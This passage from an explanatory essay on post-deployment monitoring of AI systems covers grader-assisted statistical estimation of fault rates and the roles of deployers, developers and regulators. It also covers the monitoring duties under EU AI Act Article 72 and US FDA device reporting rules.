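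human rate in the sample + λ × (grader's rate for all outputs − grader's rate in the sample)

Suppose reviewers read 5,000 random replies and find that 1.4% are faulty. The grader flags 3.2% of the same replies, but only 3.0% of all replies. The sample therefore probably has a slightly higher fault rate than the full set, and the estimate should be a little lower than 1.4%. The reduction is the 0.2-point difference between the flag rates multiplied by λ, which is set to make the estimate as precise as possible. For a grader with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity, λ is about 0.34, which gives an estimate of 1.33%. Using the grader adds about as much precision as having reviewers read 1,800 more replies.

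If the grader is useless, λ is close to zero and the estimate comes almost entirely from the human reviews. A grader with blind spots therefore makes the result less precise but doesn't systematically distort it, as long as the reviewers are right and the sample is random. In Fiedler's simulations, the method's 95% intervals contained the true difference between two models about as often as they should, even with poor graders. But the method needs a separate set of human labels for each model.

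The company can also use observed outcomes instead of reviewers' verdicts. It could check whether refunds arrived for 5,000 randomly chosen customers, then use the grader's verdicts on everyone else to make the estimate more precise. This would combine both methods in a single estimate without relying on reviewers to recognise the fault.

### Who should do the monitoring

The deployer is usually best placed to run the loop, because it can link replies to refunds and complaints and can switch versions. But it sees only its own customers and may gain little from sharing what it learns. Price (2026) points out in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* that US insurers rarely pay hospitals for continuous monitoring. Poorer hospitals may be unable to afford it, and richer ones may have little reason to do it.

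The developer can compare how the same model performs across many deployers, and it can often fix a fault for all of them. If a fault harms ten customers at each of 1,000 companies, each company may miss it, but the developer could see 10,000 similar cases. The developer can also look for uses that nobody anticipated, as Anthropic does with Clio, which groups similar Claude conversations and labels the groups. However, the developer often doesn't know what happened after a conversation, and it benefits when the results look good.

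An outside body is most useful when a company profits from the harm, as the German petrol stations did, or when only pooled records can reveal it. Outsiders can learn something from public data. Dai and colleagues cite an analysis of Reddit posts about ChatGPT that found a substantial increase in posts describing its use for therapy, companionship or emotional support after GPT-4o came out in May 2024. Someone could have spotted the trend almost as it happened, but the posts can't show how common this use was or what caused the increase.

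An outside body needs data from companies to learn more. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025) that regulators know much less than developers about the risks of AI systems. They propose requiring companies to report a narrow set of severe events, while keeping reports of milder harms voluntary. They warn that broader requirements could discourage companies from taking part or overwhelm the system with poor reports.

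This seems sensible for severe events, but it leaves low-stakes harms to voluntary reporting. For those, a regulator could ask for a few totals, such as the number of requests and bad outcomes for each version, instead of thousands of reports. It would still need staff to analyse the figures, and Gailmard and colleagues note that the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed, had a budget of only $10 million in 2024.

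These organisations need different data. A deployer can keep names and full conversations, send the developer monthly counts by version and topic, and share conversations, with personal details removed, only when an alarm flags them. Very small counts may still identify someone, so the deployer should combine them. An outside body can check the counts by examining some cases in full, but it should choose those cases itself so that the company can't show it only the good ones.

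### What the law requires

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime. Providers, usually the developers, must use the data to check that a system still meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight. High-risk systems include those used for hiring and credit scoring, and safety components in some products, but not an ordinary refund assistant.

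In July 2026, the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems through a regulation, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Council notes that the original proposal would have removed the requirement for a harmonised monitoring plan. The final text still requires each provider to have a plan, and the European Commission must publish guidance with a template.

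The postponement covers the sections that define high-risk systems and set their requirements, but not the monitoring duty in Article 72. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* therefore lists that duty as in force since 2 August 2026 for AI in certain regulated products. In practice, the duty requires little until the postponed sections apply, because providers are supposed to monitor compliance with the requirements in those sections.

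| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance and template |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements start for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements start for high-risk AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

If a high-risk system is already on the market when the Act's requirements start, the Act covers it only if its design later changes significantly. This exemption does not apply to systems intended for public authorities. A private employer's hiring system released in November 2027 could therefore stay outside Article 72 as long as its design does not change significantly.

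US rules on medical devices focus on individual events. Manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report certain events involving a device to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). These include deaths, serious injuries and, for manufacturers, malfunctions that could cause such harm if they happened again. Price stresses that the reports don't cover how well a device performs overall. If an AI tool misses slightly more tumours in one group of patients, there may be no single event that anyone recognises as reportable.

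Even the required reports are incomplete. Price cites a study which found that five devices accounted for 98% of the reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023. By January 2026, the FDA had authorised more than 1,350 AI-enabled devices. Across all medical devices, almost a third of reports arrive late, and most of those are more than six months overdue.

A developer can often get FDA clearance for an update by showing that it is substantially equivalent to the version already on sale. The FDA can therefore miss a gradual decline, just as a company can when it compares each version only with the one before it.

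Neither Article 72 nor the US reporting rule requires a company to measure outcomes for everyone its AI system affects, or to compare those outcomes with what would have happened without the system. Article 72 concerns performance, though a provider can include outcomes, and the Commission's template could encourage providers to do so. The US rule concerns outcomes, but it covers only severe events that someone has linked to a device, and the reports don't include the number of uses needed to calculate a rate. In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the real-world performance of AI devices, including how developers should use clinical outcomes when they update a model.
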